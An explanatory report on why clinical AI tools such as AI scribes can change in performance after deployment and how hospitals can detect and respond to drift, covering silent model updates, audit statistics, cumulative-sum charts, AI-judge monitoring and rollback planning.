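Many published studies do too little to validate their AI judges. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI models as judges. In 13 of them, no human experts validated the judge, and the others used a median of three experts. A hospital buying a tool can ask the supplier whether a judge's scores helped to select or train the tool, and which clinicians tested the result without using those scores. If the supplier can't answer, the hospital has to treat the supplier's score as untested and compare the tool with the hospital's current practice.

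## Why would a tool's performance change after deployment?

A tool that passed every test before launch can perform differently a year later. The supplier may have changed the model, the hospital may have changed what goes into it, or clinicians may be checking its drafts less carefully. Researchers have hardly measured these effects in live clinical use. Most of the evidence comes from rerunning an old test on newer versions of a model.

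### Changes outside the tool

The overall error rate can rise when the mix of patients changes, even if the tool works as well as before for each group. Suppose an AI scribe makes serious errors in 3% of notes for adults and 6% of notes for children. If a hospital opens a children's clinic and children's share of visits rises from 5% to 30%, the overall rate rises from 3.15% to 3.9%. The error rate can also depend on the type of visit. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found that side conversations, several speakers and complex conditions affected the quality of transcripts and notes. A scribe that works well in a dermatology clinic may therefore make more errors in a memory clinic, where a relative often does much of the talking.

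Medical practice can also change while the model stays the same. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) call this knowledge staleness in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*. A decision-support tool may keep recommending a treatment that was the first choice when its supplier trained it. A scribe may replace the unfamiliar name of a new drug with a similar-sounding older one. Updates don't always solve the problem. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested chatbots on the same 12 scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025, and only some models reflected guidelines from 2023.

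Changes to the record or the equipment can have the same effect. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a clinical system changes when the record templates it reads change. If a hospital splits its medication list into regular and as-needed medicines, a summary tool that reads only the first list will leave out as-needed painkillers. A new microphone that picks up less of the patient's voice could cause a tool to record "did not faint" as "did faint" more often. The published evidence on equipment comes from imaging tools, which use a different kind of AI. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), which concerns a radiology triage tool, lists new protocols and replaced devices among the usual explanations for drift.

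Inputs also get longer, because a patient's record grows with every visit, and some of the new text is now written by AI. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) tested how a model's earlier assessment affects its next one. The model estimated the risk that intensive-care patients would need a ventilator, either from the current data alone or with its previous assessment added. Adding the assessment increased the error in 46% of cases, reduced it in 30%, and raised the estimated risk by an average of 9.5 percentage points. The model was barely better than chance either way, and the study can't show the effect of length alone because the added text was an opinion. The result is still a reason to retest a summary tool once AI-written notes make up much of the record.

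### Changes to the tool itself

The supplier or the hospital can edit the prompt or change the documents that the tool searches. A new instruction to keep notes to one page might make an AI scribe leave out that the patient stopped taking a tablet. If someone adds a children's dosing guideline to the document library, the tool may start to retrieve it for adults.

The size of the effect is hard to predict. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 read interviews with patients in a heart trial and determine, for example, whether each had been in hospital. Its agreement with human reviewers varied only from 86.0% to 87.6% across three different prompts. Yet in the study by Asgari and colleagues, an extra processing step raised the number of major fabrications from four to 25.

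A hospital can retest a tool after a change only if it knows the change happened. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, note that users may not know when a supplier updates a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Unless the contract requires notice, the first sign may be a difference in the drafts. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, physicians said that after upgrades their scribe wrote more formally and repeated diagnoses less. A change in tone appears in every note, so it is much easier to notice than a few more omissions per hundred notes.

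Choosing a dated version of a model may not prevent silent updates. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes the same non-clinical experiment run on one dated version of GPT-4o eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. A strong effect in May was absent in June. The researchers considered a silent update the only plausible explanation, but they inferred it from the results.

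Suppliers update models to improve them, and often succeed on average, but an update can still make individual notes worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found this pattern on general, non-clinical tests, and found no single signal that reliably predicted which answers would get worse. Abridge, a scribe supplier that released new models for particular specialties in December 2025, claims in *Innovation at the Speed of Trust* that "Abridge today is always better than Abridge yesterday", which could be true on average without being true of every note.

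Suppose the old version of a tool handles 900 of 1,000 test cases correctly. The new version gets 45 of those wrong but corrects 65 of the 100 that the old version failed, so its score rises to 920. If the new failures are mostly wrong doses and the corrected ones were mostly clumsy headings, the update has made the tool more dangerous.

The number of new failures after a model update can also depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured this for models that judge how relevant a document is to a search. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with version 3.5, 4.8% of judgments got worse with one prompt and 11.5% with another. A hospital that has adapted its prompt to one model therefore can't rely on another hospital's good experience with the update.

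### When clinicians edit less

Signed notes can get worse while the drafts stay the same. Suppose 5% of an AI scribe's drafts contain a serious error, and doctors correct 40% of those drafts in the first month but 20% a year later. The share of signed notes with a serious error rises from 3% to 4%, but a test of the drafts would find a 5% error rate both times.

Much depends on those corrections. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports interviews with 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who edited drafts because of transcription errors, remarks attributed to the wrong speaker, overconfident statements and missing details, among other reasons. *For the record*, a review, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This removed nearly nine-tenths of the errors,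 far more than the physicians in the messaging simulation did. Removing only three-quarters would have left about 16%, twice as many.

It is unclear whether clinicians edit less over time. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors edited only 34 of 144 AI answers to patients' questions, and the researchers saw a risk that doctors would gradually adopt the AI's phrasing and judgment. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identifies a small group of clinicians who barely changed their drafts and suggests familiarity with the tool as one possible reason. Neither finding shows that the same clinicians edited less over time.

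Data on editing can also be hard to obtain. In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, the supplier could provide note-by-note figures for only 960 of the 7,545 notes. Even complete figures would be ambiguous, because doctors also edit less when the drafts improve. Someone has to check the signed notes against the transcripts to tell whether the remaining errors have increased.

### Evidence from predictive AI

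The strongest evidence of drift comes from predictive AI, which differs from generative AI in ways that matter here. A risk score is well calibrated if its predicted risks match actual rates, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but their calibration got worse as the rate of kidney injury and its links with the risk factors changed.

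Suppose the true risk among patients with a score of 20% falls to 10%. They are still at higher risk than patients with a score of 5%, so the tool still ranks the two groups correctly. But a hospital that treats everyone with a score above 15% will now treat many people who don't need it.

Guan and colleagues also cite a study of models that predict death in hospital, based on 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. These models could remain effective for more than a year after training, but their performance then gradually declined. Models that predict surgical risk also got worse over time in data on UK heart operations from 2012 to 2019.

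A scribe doesn't attach a probability to each note, so calibration drift has no direct counterpart in its output. The kidney study is still relevant to monitoring a scribe, because one measure of performance stayed steady while another got worse.

### Should hospitals expect LLM tools to decay?

On the traditional view, a tool's performance changes after deployment because data patterns shift. The National Academy of Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025) says that these shifts can degrade both generative and predictive models, and that both need routine monitoring and retraining.

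Kellogg and colleagues, who first made their case in a November 2025 preprint, reject the assumption behind this view. Developers train a sepsis model for one task on records from a limited group of patients. The model always fits those patients somewhat too closely, so it gets worse as later patients differ from them. Developers train an LLM on a huge, general collection of text. Most clinical tasks were probably never part of that training, yet the model can do many of them. The LLM has no original patient population for the hospital's patients to differ from, so hospitals can't assume that decline is inevitable.

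Kellogg and colleagues still expect LLMs to behave differently across populations, in ways that are hard to predict. They attribute changes in performance to surrounding conditions, such as new knowledge, prompts and the setting where people use the tool. Both sides therefore want hospitals to monitor these tools, but they disagree about whether time alone is a reason to expect decline. If it is, hospitals should plan regular retraining; otherwise, they mainly need to know when something has changed.

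Kellogg and colleagues show that decay isn't inevitable, but not that it is unlikely. Hospitals rarely know what text a supplier used for training, so they can't tell how much their patients differ from the patients it describes. The argument is also weaker for parts of a product that the supplier trained for a narrow job, such as speech recognition or notes for one specialty, because those parts resemble the older models and may decay in the same way.

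### Has anyone measured a change?

Very few published studies have measured whether a clinical LLM tool changed in live use. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a pilot in palliative medicine, two residents graded a scribe's output over time. The only statistically significant trends were rises in one resident's grades for organisation and usefulness. The remarks about upgrades in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* also come from live use, but neither study counted errors before and after an upgrade.

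Tests repeated over time provide more evidence. On three dates, Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same real interviews from one hospital. In the table, sensitivity is the share of events, such as hospital stays, that GPT-4 correctly identified. Specificity is the share of cases without an event that it correctly identified as not having one.

| Date | Agreement with reviewers | Sensitivity | Specificity |
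|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 87.5% | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| January 2024 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| April 2025 | 87.3% | 91.7% | 97.5% |

In April 2025 GPT-4 missed 8.3% of the events, about twice as many as in September 2023, and it raised far fewer false alarms. That trade-off would be a change for the worse in a tool that looks for complications after an operation. Someone who tracked only the agreement would not have noticed it, because agreement dipped and then fully recovered. Shi and colleagues were developing a rival model, which did better than GPT-4 in the same test.

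Other repeated tests found changes in both directions. *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis* reported that GPT-4's correct diagnoses on the same 75 cases fell from 29 to 19 between two versions in 2023. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* (Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested the model that ChatGPT offered as "GPT-4" on 191 questions for the UK medical licensing exam. Between June 2023 and December 2024, its score rose from 88.0% to 93.7% with multiple-choice options and from 68.1% to 81.7% without them. The paper reports a p-value of 1.00 for the increase without options, which can't be right for a net gain of 26 correct answers.

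*Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization* reports that 240 of 250 experiments had the same accuracy in August 2023 and June 2024, which suggests stability. But only about 12% of the study's full set of experiments produced an accurate answer in any of three runs, so many of the 240 may have been wrong both times.

The same study shows how much results can vary by chance. Among the experiments with at least one accurate answer, 27.5% varied in accuracy across the three runs. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 changed 25.5% of its answers to a radiology exam when researchers repeated it months later. Some of those answers might have changed even if the researchers had repeated the exam the same day. Baskaran and colleagues also asked each question only once per round.

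These results suggest that a model can change considerably while keeping its name, but they don't show a steady decline. That fits the argument by Kellogg and colleagues slightly better than the traditional view. But repeated tests use the same cases each time, so they can't show whether an unchanged model does worse as patients and medicine change, which is the point in dispute. The models tested are also several generations old.

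There are few reports of performance changing in live use, probably more because it is seldom measured than because it is stable. Researchers who have repeated a test have usually found some change, but hospitals rarely have the means to check. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* says that many users of clinical AI have little objective evidence of whether their tools help, and that not all suppliers monitor how their models perform locally.

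### Monitoring a capability across several tools

Kellogg and colleagues also propose that hospitals monitor tools in groups rather than separately, with each group relying on the same capability of the same model, such as summarising or translating. In their example, an imaginary hospital uses an LLM to summarise hospital stays, draft visit notes and write discharge instructions for patients. Reviewers find a few omissions in each, too few to cause concern. The hospital sees only after combining the results that there is a significant problem when the input exceeds a certain length. It then adds a step that shortens the input for all three tools.

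The paper gives no numbers, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose reviewers check 200 outputs from each of three tools every month and normally find an important omission in 2%, or four per tool. One month they find seven in each. For a single tool, chance alone would produce seven or more in about one month in nine, so nobody investigates. But across all three tools, they have found 21 omissions in 600 outputs instead of the expected 12, and chance would produce at least that many in only about one month in 100.

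The reviewers then sort the outputs by input length. Of the 60 with the longest inputs, 12 have an omission (20%), compared with 9 of the other 540 (1.7%). Each tool would account for about 20 of those long inputs and four of the 12 omissions, so a team reviewing one tool would have had less evidence of the pattern. With seven omissions in a month, it would also have had little reason to look for one. The hospital still has to test the remedy, because shortening the record could itself remove the mention of an old allergy.

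Combining results can also hide a problem that affects only one tool. Suppose reviewers find four omissions in the hospital summaries, four in the visit notes and ten in the discharge instructions. Ten or more in the discharge instructions would occur by chance in fewer than one month in 100. But a combined total of 18 or more would occur by chance in about six months in 100, which looks much less alarming. A hospital therefore needs to look at both the separate and combined results.

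It can also be hard to decide which tools belong together. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that their list of capabilities is incomplete and that some tasks use several. They list answering patients' questions under both simplification and clinical reasoning, so a drafted reply that misses a warning sign could count as a failure of either. An error may also come from the software around the model, such as a search that fails to retrieve the latest blood test, and may not affect the other tools. If the three tools come from different suppliers, the hospital may not know whether they use the same model.

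The proposal is also untested, and Kellogg and colleagues warn that the monitoring could be expensive. For smaller organisations, they suggest that basic safety checks and a manual review of a simple sample of summaries may be enough. They accept that some high-risk uses, such as a model that recommends treatment without a clinician's review, need individual oversight. A hospital should also check a tool that suggests drug doses separately, even if a clinician reviews every suggestion, because a few dangerous doses could go unnoticed among hundreds of harmless omissions in a combined count.

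## How can drift be detected when the right answer is rarely known?

Edits, user ratings and other easily collected signals can change within days, but each can also change for reasons unrelated to quality. Random audits are more reliable but slow. If clinicians check 50 notes a week, they need about two months to notice that serious errors have doubled, even with a chart designed for the purpose. An AI judge can check far more notes, but its scoring may shift over time, so the hospital has to monitor the judge as well.

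Serious errors are so rare that chance can hide a change in how often they occur. If 2% of notes contain one, a weekly audit of 50 notes finds one on average, but two or more in about a quarter of weeks, even if the error rate stays the same. Patient outcomes are little help because a drug missing from a note may cause harm months later at another hospital, where nobody connects the harm with the note. The hospital therefore depends on clinicians' judgments, and reviewing 50 notes at ten minutes each takes one reviewer more than eight hours.

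### What edits, ratings and complaints measure

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn a draft into the signed note. Software can calculate it for every note. If it falls, the drafts may have improved or doctors may be reading them less carefully, and an audit of the drafts helps to show which. If the drafts contain as many errors as before but doctors edit them less, more errors are probably ending up in the signed notes.

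Edit distance also ignores meaning. Correcting "did faint" to "did not faint" counts as one insertion, while rewording a paragraph about the patient's holiday might count as 40 changes. *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation* (Oberst, Liang and Lipton, 2024), a white paper from the scribe supplier Abridge, shows a similar problem with transcripts. In one of Abridge's tests, AssemblyAI's speech software had a higher word error rate than Amazon's (17.9% vs 17.1%) but captured more of the medical terms (94.6% vs 92.9%). A hospital could likewise count edits to drugs, doses, allergies and negations separately from other edits.

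Abridge also lets clinicians rate each note from one to five stars. Over three months it collected tens of thousands of ratings, with an average of 4.3 for visits in English. The average for visits in Spanish rose from 3.7 in February to 4.1 some months later. The Spanish notes may have improved, but the average would also rise if dissatisfied doctors stopped using the scribe for those visits. The ratings also don't reflect omissions that doctors fail to notice.

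Complaints and incident reports are better at revealing what goes wrong than how often. Clinicians' comments alerted Abridge to problems with spelling new drugs, distinguishing a parent from an infant patient, and handling diagnoses that a patient misstated and the clinician corrected. A supplier might not think to test for these faults. But the number of reports depends heavily on how readily staff report problems. If a hospital adds a report button to the note screen, reports may double while the error rate stays the same.

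A program can track statistics about a tool's inputs and outputs without clinical judgment, such as the length of recordings, the share of visits with an interpreter, or the number of telephone notes that contain a physical examination. Two of the scribes that Fox and colleagues audited invented such examinations, so the last statistic comes close to counting an error directly, but most errors are less obvious.

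The table shows how each signal can mislead.

| Signal | How it can suggest a decline that hasn't happened | How it can miss a real decline |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | Doctors want a different writing style | Doctors read less carefully |
| User ratings | An update changes the layout or tone | Doctors don't notice the errors |
| Complaints and incident reports | Reporting becomes easier | Staff stop reporting |
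| Input statistics | The tool handles the new patients or equipment well | An update changes the tool but not its inputs |
| Reference-set reruns | Outputs vary by chance between runs | The fault affects only new kinds of cases |
| AI-judge scores | The judge becomes stricter | The judge can't detect the error |
| Random audit | The auditors become stricter | The sample is too small |

A hospital can use the other signals to choose extra notes to read, as long as it leaves those notes out of the error rate. *How we built Scribe* describes such an arrangement at Headway, a US mental-health company, where auditors read a random sample plus every note that a clinician marked as unsatisfactory or the AI judge failed. Suppose auditors find one serious error in 50 random notes and eight in 20 flagged notes. The best estimate of the overall rate is the 2% from the random notes. Pooling all 70 would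 give 13%, but that figure would change with the number of flagged notes.

### How long does an audit take to find a change?

The simplest approach compares an audit from one period with an audit from another. Imagine that the serious-error rate rises from 2% to 4%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of notes it needs from each period is approximately:

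n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.03 × 0.97) + 0.84 × √(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96))² / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

1.96 corresponds to the false-alarm rate, 0.84 corresponds to the power, and 0.03 is the average of the two error rates. At 50 notes a week, the period after the change has to last 23 weeks, and reading the notes takes 190 hours. In the invented hospital, where 500 doctors sign 10,000 notes a day, the tool would produce about 23,000 extra faulty drafts in those 23 weeks.

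Large changes take far fewer notes to detect than small ones. Detecting a rise from 2% to 8% takes only about 200 notes per period, or four weeks, while detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800, or almost a year and a half. A modest audit is good at finding a large failure but can miss a small decline in performance for years.

A hospital that knew its normal error rate exactly would need only about 480 notes after the change, but few hospitals know it that well. After a year of audits (2,600 notes), an estimate of 2% would still be uncertain by about half a percentage point either way.

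Running the test every week instead of waiting raises the chance of a false alarm, as comparing many subgroups does. Over 23 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 69%. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) used non-clinical data to simulate the common practice of repeating a standard test on a moving window of recent scores each time a new score arrives. This gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

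### Keeping a running score

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, lets the hospital look after every note without this problem getting out of hand. The hospital picks a normal error rate, p₀, and a raised rate that it wants to detect, p₁. The score S starts at zero and changes after each audited note:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + w)

The weight w depends on what the auditor found:

- For a faulty note, w = ln(p₁ / p₀).
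- For a sound note, w = ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)).

Each weight measures how much more likely that finding is at the raised rate than at the normal rate. With p₀ = 2% and p₁ = 4%, a faulty note is twice as likely at the raised rate, so it adds ln 2 = 0.693. A sound note is slightly less likely, so it subtracts 0.021. After one faulty note, it takes 34 sound ones in a row to bring the score back to zero.

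At the normal rate, there are 49 sound notes for every faulty one. Together they subtract about 1.0 from the score, more than the faulty note adds, so the score keeps returning to zero. At 4%, there are only 24 sound notes for every faulty one, and they subtract about 0.5. The score then gains about 0.2 for every 25 notes, so it takes roughly 500 notes to reach 4. The true average is lower, about 410, because the score can't fall below zero.

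The hospital raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold, such as 4. A lower threshold triggers alarms sooner but causes more false ones. The next table gives approximate averages, with times based on 50 notes a week.

| Threshold | Time between false alarms if the rate stays at 2% | Time to an alarm if the rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,300 notes (15 months) | 290 notes (6 weeks) |
| 4 | 10,000 notes (nearly 4 years) | 410 notes (8 weeks) |
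| 5 | 28,000 notes (nearly 11 years) | 530 notes (11 weeks) |

A hospital that runs ten such charts, each with 50 notes a week and a threshold of 4, should expect a false alarm from one of them about every 20 weeks, even though that threshold looks reasonable for a single chart. If each false alarm leads to a long investigation, staff will start to ignore the alarms. The hospital can raise the threshold for less dangerous errors and keep a lower one for wrong doses.

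The chart also depends on the auditors. If they catch 60% of serious errors, a true rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% looks like a rise from 1.2% to 2.4%. On a chart designed to detect a rise from 2% to 4%, the score would tend to fall back to zero even after the errors had doubled. The hospital therefore has to set p₀ to the error rate its auditors find. It also has to keep their rubric and training constant, because stricter auditing would look the same on the chart as a worse tool.

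Surgeons already use a version of this chart that adjusts for each patient's risk, and a hospital could do the same for notes. If serious errors normally occur in 3% of adults' notes and 6% of children's, a chart designed to detect a doubling would subtract 0.031 for each adult's note without a serious error and 0.066 for each child's note without one. Opening a children's clinic then wouldn't by itself set off an alarm. The hospital would still need another way to see that children are getting worse notes, because the chart adjusts for that difference.

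### Separate tests for data and performance

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates. They propose separate tests for whether the data have changed and whether the tool's performance has worsened. The paper covers only predictive AI, and they say their framework doesn't yet handle problems such as changed prompts or fabrications.

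The data test compares patients and inputs from before and after deployment. If it finds a change, the hospital tests performance, then looks for the patients most affected. This order saves clinicians' time because comparing inputs usually requires no labels. But it assumes that the model stays the same. After a silent update, the notes may get worse even though the patients and recordings look the same as before. An LLM tool therefore still needs its scheduled retests, whatever the data test finds.

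The performance test, like a non-inferiority test, uses a margin set in advance, τ. If M₀ was the tool's performance before deployment and M₁ is its performance now, the test checks for evidence that M₀ − M₁ is greater than τ. Without such a margin, a trivial change can trigger an alarm when the sample is large. If an AI judge read 100,000 notes in each of two months and the share it flagged rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the difference would be statistically significant but might not matter.

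Dolin and colleagues also propose testing performance against a fixed minimum. This helps detect a slow decline that a hospital could miss if it keeps updating its baseline. Suppose the error rate rises from 2.0% to 2.4%, 2.8% and 3.2% in successive years. Each rise is within a tolerance of half a percentage point, but the final rate exceeds a fixed limit of 3%.

Another test is to check where the errors occur, because an overall error rate can hide a problem in one group. If interpreted visits make up 10% of the total, the error rate could rise from 2% to 11% for them and fall from 2% to 1% for everyone else, and the overall rate would still be 2%. In Li's experiments, a system that monitored all topics together never detected a mild decline in a single topic, even when it checked 30% of the items closely. Separate monitors for each topic detected the decline with the same amount of checking.

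These tests are harder to apply to text than to a few measurements. Software first has to convert each transcript into a long list of numbers that the tests can compare, and the longer the lists, the more transcripts the tests need. The result may also be hard to act on, because a hospital has much less to investigate if it learns only that the transcripts have changed than if it learns that telephone visits have doubled.

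### Getting more from each clinician's judgment

Dolin and colleagues discuss several ways to reduce the number of labels needed. A hospital can analyse results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. It can replace labels with a measure that is easier to collect, such as whether a signed note is corrected within 30 days, though the link between that measure and real errors may weaken over time. It can also ask clinicians to label the cases likely to be most informative. Those cases are not a random sample, so the analysis has to allow for how the hospital chose them.

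Prediction-powered inference combines an automated score for every case with an expert label for a few. Suppose an AI judge flags 5% of 10,000 notes. Clinicians read a random 400 of them and find serious errors in 4%, but the judge flagged 6% of those 400. The sample has a higher share of flagged notes than the full set, so 4% is probably too high. The method corrects the judge's overall rate by the difference between the clinicians' rate and the judge's rate in the sample, which gives 5% + (4% − 6%) = 3%.

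How much this helps depends on the judge's accuracy. If 2% of notes are faulty, and the judge catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, clinicians can read less than half as many notes for the same precision. At the same fault rate, a judge that catches only a quarter of faulty notes and wrongly flags 2.7% of the others would require clinicians to read about twice as many notes as they would without it. The pipeline that Fox and colleagues tested was about this accurate at detecting omissions. A weighted version of the method avoids the extra reading by relying less on a poor judge, but then the judge saves little work.

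Li used this method with two AI judges, a cheap one that scored every item and a better one that scored a sample. The method detected a decline in one topic at about a third of the cost of scoring every item with the better judge. But this saving depends on the better judge being right, which Li's other experiments give reason to doubt.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed tool

If an AI judge starts to flag more notes, the scribe may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges on the same non-clinical answers, using four sizes of the Qwen3 model and four successive releases of MiniMax. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size reliably improved accuracy, and only on two of the four datasets. None of the MiniMax updates did. A newer judge's scores therefore can't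 be assumed to be more accurate than the old judge's, or comparable with them.

Asking the same judge several times hardly helped. On one dataset, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with the majority vote of five.

Yang and colleagues also found a weakness in their own experiment with debating judges. When the software couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it didn't log how often this happened. They therefore couldn't tell whether the debates had improved the verdicts. Similarly, if a hospital's software counts unreadable verdicts as passes, an update that changes the format of the judge's replies could raise the pass rate. Yang and colleagues recommend storing the raw replies and reporting how many the software could read.

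Li's solution is an anchor set, a fixed collection of old outputs with human scores, which the current judge scores repeatedly. These notes stay the same, whereas rerunning a reference set makes the tool write new notes from old cases. A lasting change in the anchor set's scores must therefore come from the judge. For example, a judge that flagged 24 of 200 old notes in January and flags 40 of the same 200 in June has become stricter.

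| | New notes score as before | New notes score worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Old notes score as before** | No sign of a change | The tool or its inputs have probably changed |
| **Old notes score differently** | The judge has changed and may be hiding a change in the tool | The judge has changed, and the tool may have changed too |

The bottom-left case is easy to overlook because the dashboard may show no change if the scribe gets worse while the judge gets more lenient.

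Li's system monitors the old and new outputs with a betting method. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the judge's scores have drifted from the human scores. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever turning 1 into 100 is at most 1 in 100. With five scoring criteria and bets in both directions, ten series of bets run at once, so the chance that any of them ever reaches 100 is at most 10%. That limit holds however often someone checks the results. A cumulative-sum chart, by contrast, will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

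When new outputs trigger an alarm, the system waits for a set number of items, in case the old outputs trigger one too. If they do, it blames the judge. Otherwise, it blames the tool. Li tested this on ratings of chatbot answers and summaries, with 60 runs of 1,200 items for each condition:

- When the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the system detected the change in all 60 runs on the chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on the summaries. It never blamed the tool.
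- When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the system correctly blamed the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot answers and in every run on the summaries. Half of these runs also included a real decline in the tool.
- When only the tool got worse, the system correctly identified this in 41 of 60 runs on the chatbot answers and 56 of 60 on the summaries.

These results required 200 old outputs, with one rescored after every five new items. With 50 old outputs and one rescored after every 20 new items, the system detected the change of model in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. In a test with a larger, artificial change in the judge, detection with the smaller set was so slow that the system wrongly attributed the change to the tool in 48 of 60 runs on the chatbot answers. A hospital with too few old notes could therefore roll back a scribe that has nothing wrong with it.

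The system also attributes the problem to the judge whenever both alarms go off close together, even if the tool has got worse too. A hospital that then fixes the judge and stops investigating could miss a real decline in the tool, so clinicians need to read a sample of new notes after any such alarm.

Nobody has shown that this works for clinical notes. Like any reference set, the old notes will go out of date, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend combining fixed cases with clinicians' reviews of fresh ones. They also suggest a cumulative-sum chart of how often clinicians disagree with the judge. If clinicians find more and more notes without follow-up instructions while the judge's scores stay the same, the chart will rise. The hospital then has to work out whether the scribe, the judge or the mix of patients has changed.

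### What working systems have caught

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee has one of the best-known monitoring systems, VAMOS. Peter Embi, who leads the project, coined the word "algorithmovigilance" for such monitoring, by analogy with monitoring drugs for side effects. Vanderbilt University's *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) notes that few tools help hospitals monitor AI consistently across the whole organisation.

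VAMOS combines a dashboard with procedures for acting on what it shows. According to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*, staff set limits for measures such as accuracy, drift, fairness and how clinicians respond to alerts. If a measure goes outside its limits, they can investigate, notify teams, or correct or pause the model. The version Embi demonstrated included a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Vanderbilt has made the software open source, and a group of health systems including UCSF, OHSU and Mass General Brigham is developing it further. One hospital could then warn the others about a problem with a model they all use.

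Embi calls the system "a 1.0 version", and the article doesn't mention any specific failure the system has caught. The article's example is also a predictive model, whose forecasts staff can compare with actual readmissions. Vanderbilt is developing a separate system, V-CARES, for LLM tools, according to the Digital Medicine Society.

Abridge, which makes an AI scribe, says it evaluates thousands of notes every day with AI judges, which it first checks against clinicians' judgments. It also tracks star ratings, edits and reported errors. Before a new version reaches everyone, clinicians compare its notes with the old version's without knowing which is which. Oberst and colleagues explain that these comparisons use statistical tests that stay valid whenever Abridge stops them, so it can end a comparison early if the result is clear. A small group of trained early users then tries the new version.

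The problems with new drug names, infants and corrected diagnoses are the clearest examples of what Abridge's monitoring has caught. Clinicians reported all of them in comments. This shows that such comments are worth reading, but not that the automatic monitoring would detect a gradual rise in omissions. Abridge also chooses which examples to publish and has an interest in appearing careful.

The most specific examples of problems found by monitoring come from imaging, which uses a different kind of AI. FAMOS, a monitoring service for radiology tools, tracks the input images, the output values and how often radiologists agree with the AI. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a feasibility study at two NHS sites in simulated clinical settings. Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Proactive AI monitoring in radiology* reports that its pilot revealed flaws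 in the images, which staff could then correct at the source, and higher automation bias at one site. Agreement alone couldn't prove that bias, because the AI may have been right more often there. As with a fall in edits, someone has to check whether the clinicians were right to agree.

### What should happen after an alarm?

Rose, who works on monitoring at Vanderbilt, told the Digital Medicine Society that a dashboard is of little use if nobody acts on it. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends writing a plan before deployment that sets alarm thresholds, names the people responsible, and lists the steps for escalating a problem and the criteria for returning to an earlier version or retiring the tool. The Digital Medicine Society suggests naming a steward for each model, and first pausing a model, then recalibrating it and, if necessary,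 retiring it. A hospital usually can't recalibrate a supplier's LLM, so its plan also needs to name someone at the supplier who can.

If the errors are dangerous, the hospital should contain them before it looks for the cause. For example, if auditors have found wrong doses, it can stop the scribe from filling in the medicines section that day. If the only change is a rise in clumsy headings, the hospital can investigate before it acts.

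Diagnosis can begin with the cheapest explanations. Suppose a scribe's chart crosses 4 after 420 notes, 17 of them with a serious error.

1. Another clinician rereads the 17 notes, mixed with sound ones, without knowing the first verdicts. This checks whether the auditors have become stricter.
2. Staff sort the errors by clinic and type of visit. Twelve of the 17 are invented examinations in notes of telephone calls.
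3. They rerun the reference set and compare the results with the last run. The same fault now appears in old telephone cases that the scribe used to handle correctly, so a change in patients can't be the whole explanation.
4. They ask the supplier and the hospital's own IT team what has changed. The supplier says that it recently introduced a new note template.

The hospital can then turn off the examination heading for telephone visits and leave the rest of the scribe running. If an AI judge had flagged the problem, staff would also rescore the old notes before attributing it to the scribe.

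Rolling back to an earlier version would also work in this case, if the supplier still has that version and it is compatible with the hospital's current record system. It wouldn't help if the cause were a new microphone or a new group of patients. It would also bring back the earlier version's faults. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what results would trigger a rollback, and applying those criteria even if the AI judge's scores are improving.

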